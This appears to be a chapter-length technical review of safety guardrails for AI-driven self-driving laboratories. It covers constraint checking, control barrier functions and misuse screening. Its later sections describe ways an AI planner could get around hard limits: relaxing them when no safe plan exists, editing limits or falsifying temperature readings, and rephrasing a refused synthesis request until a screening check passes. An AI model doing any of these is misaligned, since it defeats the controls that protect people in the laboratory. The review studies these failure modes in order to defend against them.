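The laboratory should allow an action only if the predicted state stays inside D during and after the action. For the flask, c(x) = V − 100, where V is the volume in millilitres. The value of c(x) is −30 before the addition and would be +10 after it.

Anything the laboratory can measure or count fits this form easily. A temperature limit is T − T_max ≤ 0. The Toronto dye campaign's original limit on injections was *n* − 20 ≤ 0. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometric case from VERID, Google's simulated copy of a robotic workcell. Every block of commands must pass a virtual run in VERID before the robot receives it. An agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough 71.2 mm long, but eight tips span at least 72.0 mm. The constraint value was +0.8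 mm, above the limit of zero, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent then used seven tips, which span 63.0 mm.

Known incompatibilities can also be written in this form. Let c(x) be the number of listed incompatible pairs in the same container, so that c(x) ≤ 0 means there are none. Yang and colleagues use the warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach. Before a transfer, the monitor looks up what the destination already contains and blocks the transfer if it would combine a listed pair. VERID also checks compatibility rules, but Delley and colleagues used only dye and water in their case studies, so the studies don't show how well those rules work.

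A machine can check a rule about the order of steps only if the state it reads includes some history. It can check "Cool the plate before opening it" once the laboratory records whether the cooling step has finished. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), a later version of the paper by Tang and colleagues, describes an early example in CLAIRify, a 2023 chemistry planner that constrained the order of synthesis steps.

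Each constraint must hold separately, without trade-offs. *LabBuilder* (2026), a system that generates laboratory layouts, allows trade-offs. It scores the distance between flammable reagents and heat sources, and a pair at 90% of the required distance can earn 0.9. It then averages the three worst pairs, so a layout gets 0.67 if one pair scores zero and the other two score one. That is useful for comparing designs, but in a guardrail it would let good spacing elsewhere make up for a bottle of solvent next to a hotplate.

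The form works badly when the recorded state is wrong or incomplete. An unknown by-product has no entry in x, so no constraint can refer to it. A known substance may be present at a different concentration from the one recorded. In one of the VERID case studies, a robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step, but dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, a well would be about five times as concentrated as planned after five steps (2⁵ ÷ 1.45⁵ ≈ 5). Checking a concentration limit against the planned values would not have detected this error.

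Slow heat build-up is harder still. A temperature limit is easy to write but may give its warning too late, because a reagent can accumulate without reacting while the thermometer shows nothing unusual. Suppose a vessel with a limit of 80 °C is at 40 °C. It contains enough unreacted reagent to release 20 kJ, and its contents take 0.4 kJ to warm by one degree. If all the reagent reacted with no cooling, the temperature would rise by 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 degrees, to 90 °C. The simple limit, T − 80, is a comfortable −40. A better constraint counts the stored heat:

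c(x) = T + Q ÷ C − 80

Q is the heat that the unreacted reagent could still release, and C is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree. This gives +10, so the monitor would stop the addition. The hazard therefore fits the form if the laboratory can estimate Q. A chemist can measure the necessary values in advance for a well-studied reaction, but often nobody knows them for a new one.

### What LabGuard caught and missed

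Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 GHS statements from the public chemical database PubChem, 50 that experts wrote for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrasing expanded these to 812 examples, an average of four wordings per rule, and five annotators reviewed every one. The examples cover 15 types of constraint. Chemical incompatibility is the most common, with 132 examples, while container capacity has 24.

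Yang and colleagues used these examples to tune Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as the translator. The best version also restricted the format of the model's output and used fixed code to recognise substance names. To test the translator on unfamiliar wording, they held out each of the four sources in turn and trained on the other three. They then ran robot tasks in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory, with monitors compiled from the translated rules.

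Unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes with the untuned translator and in 23.8% with the best one. The guard was running in both cases, so the drop came from better translation. A simple pattern-matching program got 34.2%, which was better than the untuned model. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, got 32.4% without tuning. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably translate better. The results also varied a lot between the four held-out sources, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points for the untuned translator and 6.4 for the best one, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

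The best translator reproduced the condition exactly for only 23.1% of the held-out rules. This matters less if the translator gets the type of rule, the substances and the actions right, because the ready-made check can then supply much of the rest. The low rate is still a good reason for a chemist to read every compiled rule, especially the numbers, before the laboratory relies on it.

A separate stress test used 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe and 30 were safe:

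| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Best translator | 41 | 7 |
| Perfect human labels | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 16 unsafe scenarios even with perfect labels, because catching them requires types of rule it does not have, such as one for tracking reactions that give off heat. With the best translator, it missed another 13 because of translation errors. A better language model could therefore raise the score from 41 to 54 at most, and raising it further would require new types of rule.

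The best translator's monitors flagged 7 of the 30 safe scenarios, and false alarms at that rate would tempt staff to switch the guard off. The problem may be smaller in routine work, since the guard changed or blocked fewer than 0.5% of control steps in the simulated robot tasks.

These tests all ran in simulation, without the sensor noise, calibration errors and spills of a real laboratory, and Yang and colleagues say their results do not establish real-world safety. The violation counts for the main robot tasks, between 0.2 and 0.6 per episode with the full guard, come from the guard's own log, as do the unsafe-event rates. The guard cannot log a breach of a rule it doesn't have, so these figures probably understate the danger.

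Another test, in which a robot with a poor controller had to pour a liquid, was meant to avoid this problem. The full guard cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The main text describes the scorer as independent of the guard, but according to an appendix it replayed each run through a checker built from the same kind of compiled monitors, so it would probably miss the same violations. Limits on the arm's movement alone cut violations to 0.9, so the test would be weak evidence for the chemical rules even with an independent scorer. The stress test is more convincing because its scenarios were labelled safe or unsafe in advance.

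### Rules that nobody wrote

The 16 missed scenarios show that a laboratory can have a gap in its protection even if nobody removes a guardrail. The robot can do something that no rule covers while all the monitors are running and the logs show no violations. The proportion missed, 16 in 70, depends on which scenarios Yang and colleagues chose, so it is not an estimate for real laboratories.

LabGuard's incompatibility check has a similar gap, because it treats two substances as compatible unless its registry lists them as a dangerous pair. A laboratory with 200 reagents has 19,900 possible pairs, and nobody is likely to have examined them all. The same reagents also form about 1.3 million possible combinations of three, which a table of pairs cannot represent.

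Chemists share what they learn about dangerous combinations. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Safety Library*, set out to expand an open collection of hazardous reactions by looking for more dangerous combinations of reagents. Such collections are worth loading into a laboratory's registry, but they will always be incomplete. Stuart (2023), in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, points out that laboratory work is often novel and that the literature chemists use to develop procedures describes the risks of that work poorly. This is a particular problem for self-driving laboratories, many of which exist to try new combinations.

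A rule can also be lost during translation. LabGuard's compiler rejects a form that is invalid or that it has no monitor for. This is sensible for a compiler, but it leaves the laboratory without the rule. It would be safer to keep the laboratory from starting until a person has repaired each rejected rule or found another way to control the hazard.

It helps to write the operating domain as a list of allowed reagent pairs rather than a list of known dangerous ones. The laboratory would run only pairs that a chemist has approved and hold any other pair for a decision. Reviewing 19,900 pairs is impractical, but a single campaign may use only ten reagents, which make 45 pairs, and a chemist could review those in an afternoon. The same approach works for hazards that the laboratory cannot monitor. For example, a laboratory that cannot track stored heat should leave strongly heat-releasing reactions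 out of its operating domain and run them only with a chemist present. An allowed list does not deal with unknown by-products, but it limits the mixtures in which they can form.

Someone can also weaken a rule without deleting it. When the Toronto researcher raised the injection limit, the rule stayed in force with a different number. Anyone who can edit the rules or the registry of substances could also raise a temperature limit, or change a response from "block" to "log". The number of active rules would stay the same, so an inspector has to compare the contents of the rules with the version the laboratory approved.

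### When a model judges the hazard

A language model can assess a plan that no rule covers. It may detect, for instance, that a new combination of reagents resembles one known to react violently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their Toronto system makes no such assessment, and describe its checks as "operational rather than chemical". The checks stopped requests for reasons such as a full queue or a repeated call, and none assessed whether an experiment was dangerous.

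To fill this gap, Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues described in a June 2026 preprint as "an agent for chemical safety". It would assess an experiment's hazards before a researcher approves the campaign's limits. Liu and colleagues propose this as future work and have not tested the combination. Assessing hazards before approval makes sense because there is time for a slow assessment, a person can question it, and any conclusion can become a numerical limit that ordinary code then enforces.

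Relying on a model's judgement alone would be risky. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that language models struggle with long plans and may miss critical safety checkpoints in a synthesis with many steps. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, uses the term "paper safety" for an agent that can recite a safety rule but fails to apply it in a real scene. Such an agent might correctly explain why overfilling the flask is dangerous and then add the 40 mL anyway. A fixed rule applies the same calculation every time, however persuasive the user is, but it cannot respond to a danger that nobody foresaw.

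*ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early chemistry agent with a tool that automatically checks a requested molecule against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops if it finds a match. A second tool uses a language model to summarise a substance's hazards for the user. The check works even if nobody reads its output, but the summary only informs the user, who may not be there during an overnight run.

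A laboratory can give the model more authority than this without depending on it. It could let the model stop a plan or request a tighter limit, but never approve something that a fixed rule forbids. The fixed rules would still apply if a user deceived the model or the model made a mistake. This arrangement would cause more false alarms, and a chemist would have to spend time resolving each one.

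## Making the planner obey safety limits

The rules in an operating domain protect a laboratory only if the planner has to obey them. Most planners score each plan on expected yield, speed or information, then use the scores to choose between plans. Engineers can add a safety rule as a penalty, which subtracts points from any plan that breaks the rule, or as a hard constraint, which excludes any such plan whatever its score.

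### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose a plan loses 10 points for overheating a vessel and gains 12 for the extra yield from the heat. A planner that maximises its score will overheat the vessel even when it is working as designed, because the plan gains 2 points overall. Raising the penalty to 15 solves the problem only until the planner finds a plan that gains 16, and a laboratory searching for unusually good results cannot know its largest possible gain in advance. Under a hard constraint, the software discards overheating plans before comparing scores.

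Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements. They write about training neural networks, but much of their argument carries over to laboratories, including the point that sometimes no fixed penalty, whatever its size, gives the right behaviour. Suppose a heater can reach any temperature T from 20 to 120 °C, and the limit is 80 °C. The planner gains (T − 20)² ÷ 100 points, so each extra degree is worth more than the last, but it loses a fixed number of points for every degree above 20 °C. If the penalty is below 1 point per degree, the planner scores highest at 120 °C. If it is above 1 point, the planner scores highest at 20 °C, with no heating. No penalty makes it choose 80 °C, the best permitted temperature. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for an example of the same shape.

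Penalizing only the degrees above 80 would work here if the penalty were more than 1.6 points per degree. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. But whoever sets the penalty still has to know how much the planner could gain by breaking the limit.

Their other argument bears directly on removal. An inspector can check a limit of 80 °C against the temperature log, but a penalty of 10 points doesn't guarantee any particular temperature. Cutting the penalty to 8 weakens the rule but looks like ordinary tuning. Raising the limit to 90 °C may be just as easy, but it is much harder to pass off as routine.

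Penalties are fine for preferences such as saving solvent. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but break it on new data. A laboratory therefore has to check every plan its planner produces, even if it trained the planner under a constraint.

### When no safe plan exists

A hard constraint sometimes rules out every plan. For example, a chemist might ask for a product that forms only above 100 °C, in a vessel with a limit of 80 °C. The planner should return no plan and report which limits conflict with the request. A person can then change the goal, find a vessel with a higher limit or apply for a different limit. The planner should never relax a limit by itself, even temporarily, because a user could then remove any limit by asking for something impossible under it.

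A planner can handle conflicts with safety limits more easily if its scientific goal can give way. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, use the example of adaptive cruise control. The controller holds the driver's chosen speed when it can, but gives it up when necessary to keep a safe distance from the car in front. They contrast this with an earlier method that had to satisfy both aims at once and could produce no command when they conflicted. A laboratory planner can similarly accept a lower yield or a slower reaction to stay within its safety limits.

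Once the vessel is hot, the system needs a safe action to take even if the planner returns no plan. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that a safety filter may have no solution when the safety limits conflict with what the actuators can do. For a class of simple systems, they calculate in advance the region where a permitted command exists. A laboratory can apply a rougher version of this idea by refusing to start a reaction unless the cooler can handle the most heat the reaction could plausibly produce. It also needs a prepared fallback for each hazardous step, such as stopping the feed, cooling at full power and calling a person. The safety controller should be able to carry out this fallback without the planner.

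### A control barrier function for a heated vessel

A hot heater keeps warming the vessel after it switches off, so a controller that switches off the heater only when the vessel reaches its temperature limit has usually acted too late. A control barrier function restricts how fast the system may approach the limit.

Take a vessel with a limit of 80 °C and let T be its temperature. The remaining margin is

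h = 80 − T

This is positive below the limit, zero at the limit and negative above it. The engineers then choose how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose it may fall by no more than a tenth of its current value each minute:

dh/dt ≥ −0.1h

The margin falls exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so dh/dt = −dT/dt. Substituting this into the rule gives

dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (80 − T)

At 74 °C the margin is 6 degrees, so the vessel may warm by 0.6 °C a minute. If the planner requests 2 °C a minute, the controller cuts the request to 0.6. The permitted rise shrinks as the vessel gets hotter:

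| Temperature (°C) | Margin h (°C) | Fastest permitted rise (°C per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 74 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 79 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 82 | −2 | −0.2 (the vessel must cool) |

A vessel that starts at 74 °C and always warms as fast as the rule allows has a margin of 6e^(−0.1t) after t minutes. It reaches 77.8 °C after 10 minutes and 79.7 °C after 30, but never reaches 80 °C. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the rule always holds, a system that starts within its limits stays within them. If something pushes the system outside its limits, the same rule brings it back towards them.

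The figure of 0.1 is a choice. It makes the controller start to reduce a request for 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, whereas 0.5 would delay this until 76 °C, which saves time but needs equipment that can respond quickly. The controller must also recalculate often, because if it allowed 0.6 °C a minute at 74 °C and kept that rate for 20 minutes, the vessel would reach 86 °C.

### Heat that the model leaves out

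The calculation assumes that the vessel warms at the rate the controller commands. Suppose the reaction also releases heat that the engineers did not include, enough to warm the vessel by 0.5 °C a minute. The actual rise, at the fastest rate the controller permits, is then

dT/dt = 0.1 × (80 − T) + 0.5 = 0.1 × (85 − T)

The temperature stops rising only when this reaches zero, at 85 °C, so the vessel settles 5 degrees above its limit even though the controller has followed its rule throughout. A more cautious planner would not help much. Even if its commands were only to hold the temperature steady, the reaction would warm the vessel past 80 °C, and the controller would not cool it fast enough to balance the reaction until the vessel reached 85 °C.

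Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, derive a general version of this result. A bounded disturbance enlarges the region the system may enter, and for a rule like the vessel's, the overshoot is at most the disturbance divided by the rate in the rule. Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 degrees.

Engineers can compensate by giving the controller a limit of 75 °C, or by subtracting 0.5 from every permitted rise. Either correction works only if the missing heat never adds more than 0.5 °C a minute, which is risky to assume for a reaction that speeds up as it warms. Kolathaya and Ames show a similar danger in a mathematical example, where a controller is safe by itself but a small constant disturbance has a growing effect and drives the system ever further from safety.

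The vessel also settles at 85 °C only if the cooler can cool it by 0.5 °C a minute. If the cooler can manage only 0.3 °C a minute, the vessel keeps warming by 0.2 °C a minute, or 12 °C an hour, for as long as the reaction produces heat at the same rate.

Sensor errors add to the overshoot. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the vessel settles at 88 °C instead of 85 °C. Kolathaya and Ames cite earlier trials in which small sensing errors caused cars to cross the edges of narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and control led flying robots to collide.

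The margin must also depend on something the controller can change. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to safety filters, points out that a barrier rule is unenforceable where the command has no direct effect on h. This can happen with a pump that feeds reagent into the vessel. If the reagent accumulates before it reacts, adding more does not raise the temperature at once, so a margin based only on temperature does not make the controller slow the pump.

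Counting the stored heat solves this:

h = 80 − T − Q ÷ C

As in the operating domain's stored-heat limit, Q ÷ C is how many degrees the unreacted reagent could still warm the contents. The margin now shrinks as soon as the pump adds reagent. Suppose the vessel is at 40 °C with the heater off, and the unreacted reagent could warm it by another 20 degrees. The margin is then 20 degrees, so it is allowed to shrink by at most 2 degrees a minute. If it takes 0.4 kJ to warm the contents by one degree, the pump may add reagent carrying at most 0.8 kJ of potential heat each minute.

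### The smallest change that satisfies every limit

A real laboratory has many limits and many controls. *Safe-SDL* uses a general filter that takes the planner's command and finds the closest command that satisfies all the limits:

u* = the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖²

subject to ∇hⱼ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γhⱼ(x) for every limit j

Here x is the state of the laboratory, u_AI is the planner's command, and u* is the command the hardware receives. The expression f(x) + g(x)u models how the state will change, where f describes what happens without any command and g describes the effect of the command. Multiplying this expression by ∇hⱼ gives the rate at which margin j would change. The number γ sets how quickly a margin may shrink, like the 0.1 in the vessel example.

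Suppose the temperature limit allows a rise of 0.6 °C a minute and the pressure limit allows only 0.4. The filter cuts a request for 2 °C a minute to 0.4 and leaves a request for 0.3 unchanged. It works the same way whether the request comes from a language model, a simple optimiser or a person typing commands.

The smallest numerical change to a command may not be the one that alters the chemistry least. When a command sets both a heating rate and a flow rate, the formula adds squared degrees to squared millilitres, so engineers must decide how large a change in one counts as equal to a given change in the other. The filter also suits continuous controls better than single steps in a recipe, because it is usually better to block an unsafe step than to adjust it.

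### From a request to a confirmed result

Laboratory commands usually arrive as separate steps, and the laboratory may change between one step and the next. *Safe-SDL* therefore treats each physical operation as a transaction, an idea borrowed from databases. It calls the protocol CRUTD, after Create, Read, Undergo, Test and Do, with a confirmation at the end. In plainer terms, the phases are:

| Phase | What happens | Failure it can catch |
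|---|---|---|
| Request | The planner states the change it wants, and the system logs the request and the reasoning behind it | A command with no stated target or traceable origin |
| Lock | The system reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings | Two programs using one vessel, or a plan based on old readings |
| Simulate | A digital twin runs the operation from beginning to end | A dangerous moment on the way to a safe final state |
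| Test | A checker compares the simulated run with the operating domain and the safety margins | A breach of a written limit |
| Execute | The hardware acts, and software compares the sensor readings with the prediction | A fault, or a reaction that the simulation predicted wrongly |
| Confirm | The system checks that the result matches the target, then releases the equipment | A transfer that failed without an error message |

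A digital twin is a simulated copy of the laboratory, updated with sensor readings and command logs. It has to simulate the whole operation because an operation can be dangerous partway through and still end in a safe state. In *Safe-SDL*'s example of a catalyst added all at once, the danger was a predicted spike to 300 °C, even though the finished mixture might have been harmless after it cooled.

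If the test or the execution fails, the protocol aborts the transaction, rolls back what it can and logs the failure. The comparison with databases is weakest at rollback, because a robot cannot take a reagent back out of a mixture. For a chemical step, rollback can often mean only bringing the equipment to a safe state, so the checks before execution matter more. The lock is also limited, since it stops other programs from using the vessel but does not stop a person from using it by hand.

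*Safe-SDL* recommends simulating familiar operations with simple models, which can return a result in less than a second, and novel or extreme operations with detailed models of heat flow and reaction speed. It also describes digital twins that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. A plan should then pass only if the hottest plausible outcome stays within the limit.

The simulation and the barrier function may share a mistake. If engineers use the same model for both and leave out the 0.5 °C a minute of reaction heat, the simulation will predict that the vessel stays below 80 °C, and the test will pass. Comparing predicted and measured temperatures during execution could still catch the error, because the missing heat affects the real vessel. If the vessel started at 74 °C and heated at the fastest permitted rate, it would reach 78.4 °C after about five minutes, 2 degrees hotter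 than predicted. A program that aborted at that difference would act almost three minutes before the vessel passed 80 °C.

The protocol is a sensible design, but *Safe-SDL* does not report how many dangerous plans each phase stopped, or how many safe ones.

### Acting on an uncertain state

Every check described so far relies on the system's record of the laboratory, which may be wrong. The simplest precaution is to calculate with the worst plausible reading. If one thermometer in the vessel reads 74 °C and another reads 77 °C, the controller should use 77 °C and allow a rise of only 0.3 °C a minute. This is harder for a spill or a badly placed vial, because no single number describes either.

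Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built *PREVENT*, a system for a mobile robot that carries samples between instruments. Such robots normally operate as if everything has gone to plan, so one may drive over a dropped vial that is too small for its laser scanner to detect. PREVENT adds cameras and gas sensors, and arranges the checks in a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that determines which check or action comes next.

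While the robot drives, a small image-recognition model continuously checks the floor up to 0.7 metres ahead, and a gas sensor measures solvent vapour. If either signals a hazard, the robot stops. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, then classifies what the camera recorded. The robot continues if the object belongs to a class listed as safe. Otherwise it sends the chemists a picture and the readings, and waits until someone tells it to continue. The robot inspects the target in a similar way before picking up or putting down a rack.

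None of the sensors was reliable enough by itself:

| Check | Accuracy across three tasks |
|---|---|
| Small image model: hazard or no hazard | 92–97% |
| Vision-language model without extra training: type of hazard | 40–63% |
| The same model after training on images of the tasks | 90–98% |
| Gas sensor | 88–90% |

The small image model missed some transparent objects, and isopropanol vapour often stayed below the gas sensor's threshold. Combining the checks in the right order worked much better. Veeramani and colleagues ran the full system 30 times with a hazard and 30 times without one, and it missed no hazards and raised no false alarms. Without PREVENT, the robot failed in every run with a hazard.

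Thirty runs are too few to show that the miss rate is very low. A system that missed almost one hazard in ten would have about a 5% chance of missing none in 30 runs. The researchers also staged the hazards themselves, and the models need further training before they can work on other tasks. When there was no hazard, the checks made the driving task take 8% longer and the two handling tasks 15% and 57% longer. The longest of these delays could tempt staff to turn the inspection off.

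Chemist Eye, the camera system that monitors the whole room, also uses a vision-language model to help decide where the mobile robots should go. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested it in simulation, replaying recordings from their University of Liverpool laboratory, because staging real fires and medical emergencies near robots would have been dangerous. They report 88% accuracy in spotting possible hazards and 95% in deciding what the robots should do.

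The 95% depends heavily on help from ordinary code. In one test, the model received a map with a fire on it and had to choose positions for three robots. The researchers gave it no list of positions, a list of every valid position, or a list of only the safe ones. The number of successful answers on the more realistic of two maps was:

| What the model received | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|
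| Map only | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Map and all valid positions | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Map and only the safe positions | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The safe list came from drawing a perimeter around people and danger areas and removing every position inside it. A hard constraint works this way, by removing dangerous choices before the model decides. But the model received the list only as part of its instructions and could still ignore it. In a similar test with an injured person, LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts on the simpler map even with the safe list, and its most common error was naming positions that did not exist. To make the constraint hard, the software would also have to reject any answer that is not on the list.

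These are small, old models, and newer ones would probably do better. They were also slow. Assessing an image took 3 to 10 seconds in the main tests, and a solvent fire can spread before the robots have moved. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" and are better suited to alerting people. The simple parts of the system were more dependable. Once it had detected a missing lab coat, a fixed rule froze the robots every time.

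Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, use disagreement between copies of a robot-arm control program to measure its uncertainty. They trained up to 15 copies, each on a different random quarter of 4,000 simulated demonstrations. The arm follows the average of their commands. When the copies disagree strongly for long enough, control passes to a slower backup program with fixed rules. The researchers set the disagreement threshold using levels recorded in successful runs, so they didn't need to list every possible failure.

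In simulation, switching to the backup raised the success rate on all three tasks:

| Task | One program | Best result with several copies and the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a vial or beaker | 75.7% | 99.3% |
| Move it to another instrument | 67.7% | 98.3% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 68.0% |

A robot can fail a task without harming anything, for example by running out of time. Jones and colleagues separately counted how often the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. For moving an object, the rate fell from 11.3% of attempts with one program to 3% or less with several copies and the backup. For inserting a vial, it fell from 62.3% to between 23% and 35%, but the backup contributed little to this drop, since one group of copies without the backup had a rate of 21%, lower than any version with it.

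The backup often took over too late, after a vial had toppled out of the rack and no controller could finish the task. Sometimes a vial sat badly in the rack but the copies didn't disagree enough to reach the threshold, so the backup never took over. Measuring disagreement also can't catch a mistake that all the copies have learned. The backup occasionally tipped an object itself because it took control at a bad moment. A fallback therefore needs its own safety tests, especially for takeovers halfway through a movement. Jones and colleagues also ran the moving task on a real robot, but the success and safety rates all come from simulation.

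### What a hard constraint cannot prevent

The planner cannot override a hard constraint, but other people or programs may be able to get around it. For example, the planner cannot get permission to heat the vessel from 74 °C at 2 °C a minute, however much yield the plan offers. But that permission depends on a calculation using the limit and the measured temperature, so a person or program that can change either value can change the result.

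If someone raises the limit from 80 to 100 °C, the permitted rise at 74 °C becomes 0.1 × (100 − 74) = 2.6 °C a minute. If the limit stays at 80 °C but the thermometer falsely reads 54 °C, the permitted rise is also 0.1 × (80 − 54) = 2.6 °C a minute. In both cases the filter passes the request for 2 °C a minute unchanged and reports no violation. The planner could cause either error if it had permission to edit the limit or write to the temperature record. The filter therefore protects the vessel only while permissions, wiring and locks prevent anyone who might want the extra heat from tampering with the limits and sensors.

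## Deciding which products and customers to refuse

A laboratory can keep every vessel below its temperature limit, with accurate sensors and unaltered settings, and still make something it should have refused to make. Preventing misuse therefore requires separate guardrails on what the laboratory makes and for whom.

A biology laboratory in Shanghai drew attention to this gap in November 2026. AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses language-model agents to turn a plain-language request into a DNA experiment. *Nature* published the work on 4 November. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the system stored digital data in DNA and recovered it without error after 11,382 instrument operations.

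AutoDNA's agents check their work as they go. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025 preprint) describes one agent that compares each plan with the reagents in stock, so that the planner can drop any procedure the laboratory cannot supply. Another agent writes the instrument code and checks it against the equipment's documentation. In one test it found a missing transfer step, without which the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. According to *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), the system also runs the code in a simulation before using the hardware.

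These checks help the experiment work, but they don't assess whether anyone should run it. Turner quotes James Zou's commentary accompanying the *Nature* paper: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou called for laboratories to screen experiments before running them. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the AutoDNA paper, said the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorization and a way to pause experiments in progress.

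Nobody has shown that AutoDNA is dangerous. Turner notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and fixed some equipment failures, and that the demonstrations involved no cells or animals. The paper does not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. Protections against accidents and theft also overlap. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that tracking dangerous materials and controlling access to them reduces both. These controls don't help much, though, if nobody examines the orders.

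### Five chances to refuse

A synthesis laboratory can refuse an order at five points, each of which adds information that the others lack:

| Point of control | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's goal, in the user's own words | Whether the user is telling the truth |
| The planned product | The exact molecule, and the substances made on the way to it | Who wants it and why |
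| The reagents | What leaves the stockroom, and how much of it over many experiments | What the reagents will become, since most have many uses |
| The customer | A verified identity, an employer, a purpose and a history of orders | What the robots actually make |
| Release of the material | The measured identity and quantity of the finished product | How to prevent a synthesis that has already happened |

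The earlier checks require fewer resources and can stop a dangerous material from being made, but they rely on descriptions, while the release check relies on measurements of the material itself. Someone other than the customer can compare these measurements with the approved plan before unlocking the store that holds the product. The release check matters most where the laboratory ships material, because a customer who receives only data gets much less from a forbidden synthesis than one who receives a vial.

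Only the customer check can establish a legitimate reason for making a hazardous substance. A group developing an antidote may need a small amount of the same poison that a criminal wants. Both requests involve the same molecule and reagents, so the laboratory has to find out who the customer is and whether the stated project exists.

### ChemCrow's mix of fixed and prompted rules

ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, checks requests against lists of chemical weapons and focuses mainly on the planned product. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, describes both hard-coded and prompted safety rules.

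The hard-coded part runs automatically when a user asks for a synthesis. It looks for the molecule in the three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and in a list of weapons precursors from the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls. If the molecule is on any of these lists, the agent stops. A second check looks up whether the molecule is rated explosive under the GHS, the international labelling scheme.

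If the molecule is on neither weapons list, the software calculates how closely it resembles the listed ones and gives a warning above a set threshold. It first reduces each molecule to a fingerprint, a record of the small structural features it contains. It then compares two fingerprints with the Tanimoto measure:

similarity = shared features ÷ (features in A + features in B − shared features)

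If one molecule has 20 features, another has 25, and they share 15, their similarity is 15 ÷ (20 + 25 − 15) = 0.5. Identical fingerprints score 1. The measure compares structure rather than toxicity, and a small structural change can greatly change what a molecule does in the body. A high score is therefore a reason for a chemist to examine the molecule, but a low score does not prove it is safe.

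The prompted part consists of instructions to the model, such as checking safety information before going further. If the database has no entry for a substance, the model may summarise the hazards from its own knowledge but must say so. Persuasive wording could affect this part but not the list check.

ChemCrow prompts the user for permission before the robot starts. This can catch a mistaken plan, but it doesn't stop a user who wants the forbidden product. To prevent misuse, permission has to come from someone other than the user.

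ChemCrow also revises procedures that the robotic platform rejects. If a procedure has too little solvent, for example, the agent adds more and resubmits until the procedure passes. This works well for operational errors, but a misuse check should be outside any such loop, because an agent that keeps revising a refused request may eventually find a version that passes, even without intending to deceive anyone. It is safer to end the run after a refusal and refer the request to a person.

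Bran and colleagues had expert chemists grade ChemCrow on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how fully it completed each task. These grades don't measure the miss rate of the safety checks. A GPT-4 grader preferred fluent answers from GPT-4 alone, while the chemists preferred ChemCrow's more accurate ones, so a language model judging customers' explanations might also favor fluency over accuracy. Newer models are probably better judges, but a laboratory should test this before relying on one to assess a well-written statement of purpose.

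Later systems have not always included a product check. The automatic checks in the Toronto dye project did not assess chemical danger, and the AutoDNA checks described above deal with stock and code. Some prototypes are designed to screen the whole experiment. *OmnyraCloud*, a hackathon report by Mathew, describes a language-model pipeline that reads a complete laboratory protocol, because screening DNA sequences cannot assess a workflow that contains no synthetic DNA. In another hackathon prototype, by Gault, fixed rules produce the findings, and any override by the optional language model leaves a trace in the report. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but neither project is strong evidence that protocol screening works in practice.

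### What the official lists leave out

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sorts its listed chemicals into three schedules, partly by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 chemicals have few or no uses outside weapons, while industry makes some Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A laboratory might refuse requests for Schedule 1 chemicals and send requests for Schedule 3 chemicals to a reviewer. ChemCrow stops for chemicals on all three schedules, which is simpler and harder to dispute but blocks more ordinary chemistry.

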